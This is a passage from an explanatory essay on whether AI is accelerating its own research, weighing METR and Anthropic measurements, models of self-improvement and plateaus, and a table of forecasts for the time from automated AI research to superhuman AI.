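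The estimate relies on engineers' own reports and on an index whose points may not represent equal amounts of ability. In a July note (METR, 2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists behind the work, called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the effect has been growing, so a figure below the threshold today could be above it in a year or two.

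*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that measures whether each improvement leads to more or less improvement in the next generation. Above 1, gains build on one another, but the effect may take several generations to become visible. Below 1, progress can still be rapid if it has other causes, such as growing investment, so fast progress by itself wouldn't show that AI had crossed the threshold.

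AI companies use their own systems heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023–2025 to using agents that write and edit whole files. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Claude models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

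Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's later estimate of a near-doubling doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it is imprecise and includes newer models. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). This shows that researchers are using AI more, but not necessarily that they are making faster progress, because they may be using it for experiments they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to run.

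### New methods or refinements?

To end a plateau, AI would have to find a new method, but the evidence so far is mostly about improving the current one. According to The Decoder, METR counted 82 steps in the NanoGPT speedrun contest that together made training 33 times as fast, or about 4% each. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models continue from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. AI agents had made only small contributions.

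The test was hard because people had already found the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with a harvest. It responds to several researchers, including Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao, who say that AI now contributes to research by itself but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that can reach only the low fruit will do very well in a new orchard and then slow down, so its output in the first few months would be weak evidence of whether it could ever reach the top of the tree. AI that speeds up refinement could even make a plateau arrive sooner, by using up the current method's remaining gains.

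In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to real research by giving them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models have since overtaken the one the agents used, Claude Opus 4.8. Still, the failure fits METR's finding that models do worse when a task calls for judgment.

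Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, gave a reason to expect this in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He thinks AI research agents will become good at quick trial and error that improves a narrow measure, such as the loss. That is useful, but he doesn't think it is how somebody decides to build GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning until it produces o1. The people behind those projects had to bet a lot of compute on a result that no existing measure predicted.

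The mathematical results that changed Patel's mind are evidence on the other side, since solving a famous open problem takes more than refinement. But a computer or an expert can check a proof, and only some breakthroughs in AI would be almost as easy to check. If the next one resembles the transformer, an agent could recognise it by training small models and comparing their scaling curves. If AI instead lacks the ability to learn over months of work, somebody first has to design a good test of that ability, and models did badly when METR asked them to design tests. So AI researchers may shorten a plateau a great deal if the missing method improves results on a familiar measure, and much less if it doesn't.

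### How long might the interval be?

Daniel Kokotajlo's group, whose later forecasts rely on METR's time horizons, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Reed, it forecasts that AI that fully automates coding will lead within a year to AI "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". The other forecasts start and finish at different points, so they aren't directly comparable.

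| Forecast | Starting point | Time to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI fully automates coding | Within a year |
| Eth and Davidson | AI fully automates AI research | Possibly months, if there is a software intelligence explosion |
| Byrnes | A new method first does something impressive | 0 to 2 years |
| Greenblatt | Depends on what one counts | Six months to a few years, perhaps a decade |
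| Reed | AI fully automates AI research | No figure, but not soon without wide use in the economy |

*AI 2027* assumes that AI will eventually make research progress around 100 times as fast, even counting the time experiments take. At that rate, an eight-year wait for a breakthrough would last about a month. But if experiments can't speed up, the wait could shrink to a year only if experiments took up less than one of those eight years. Byrnes avoids this problem because he expects the decisive experiments to need little compute. But his short interval starts only after the breakthrough, which he thinks could be 25 years away.
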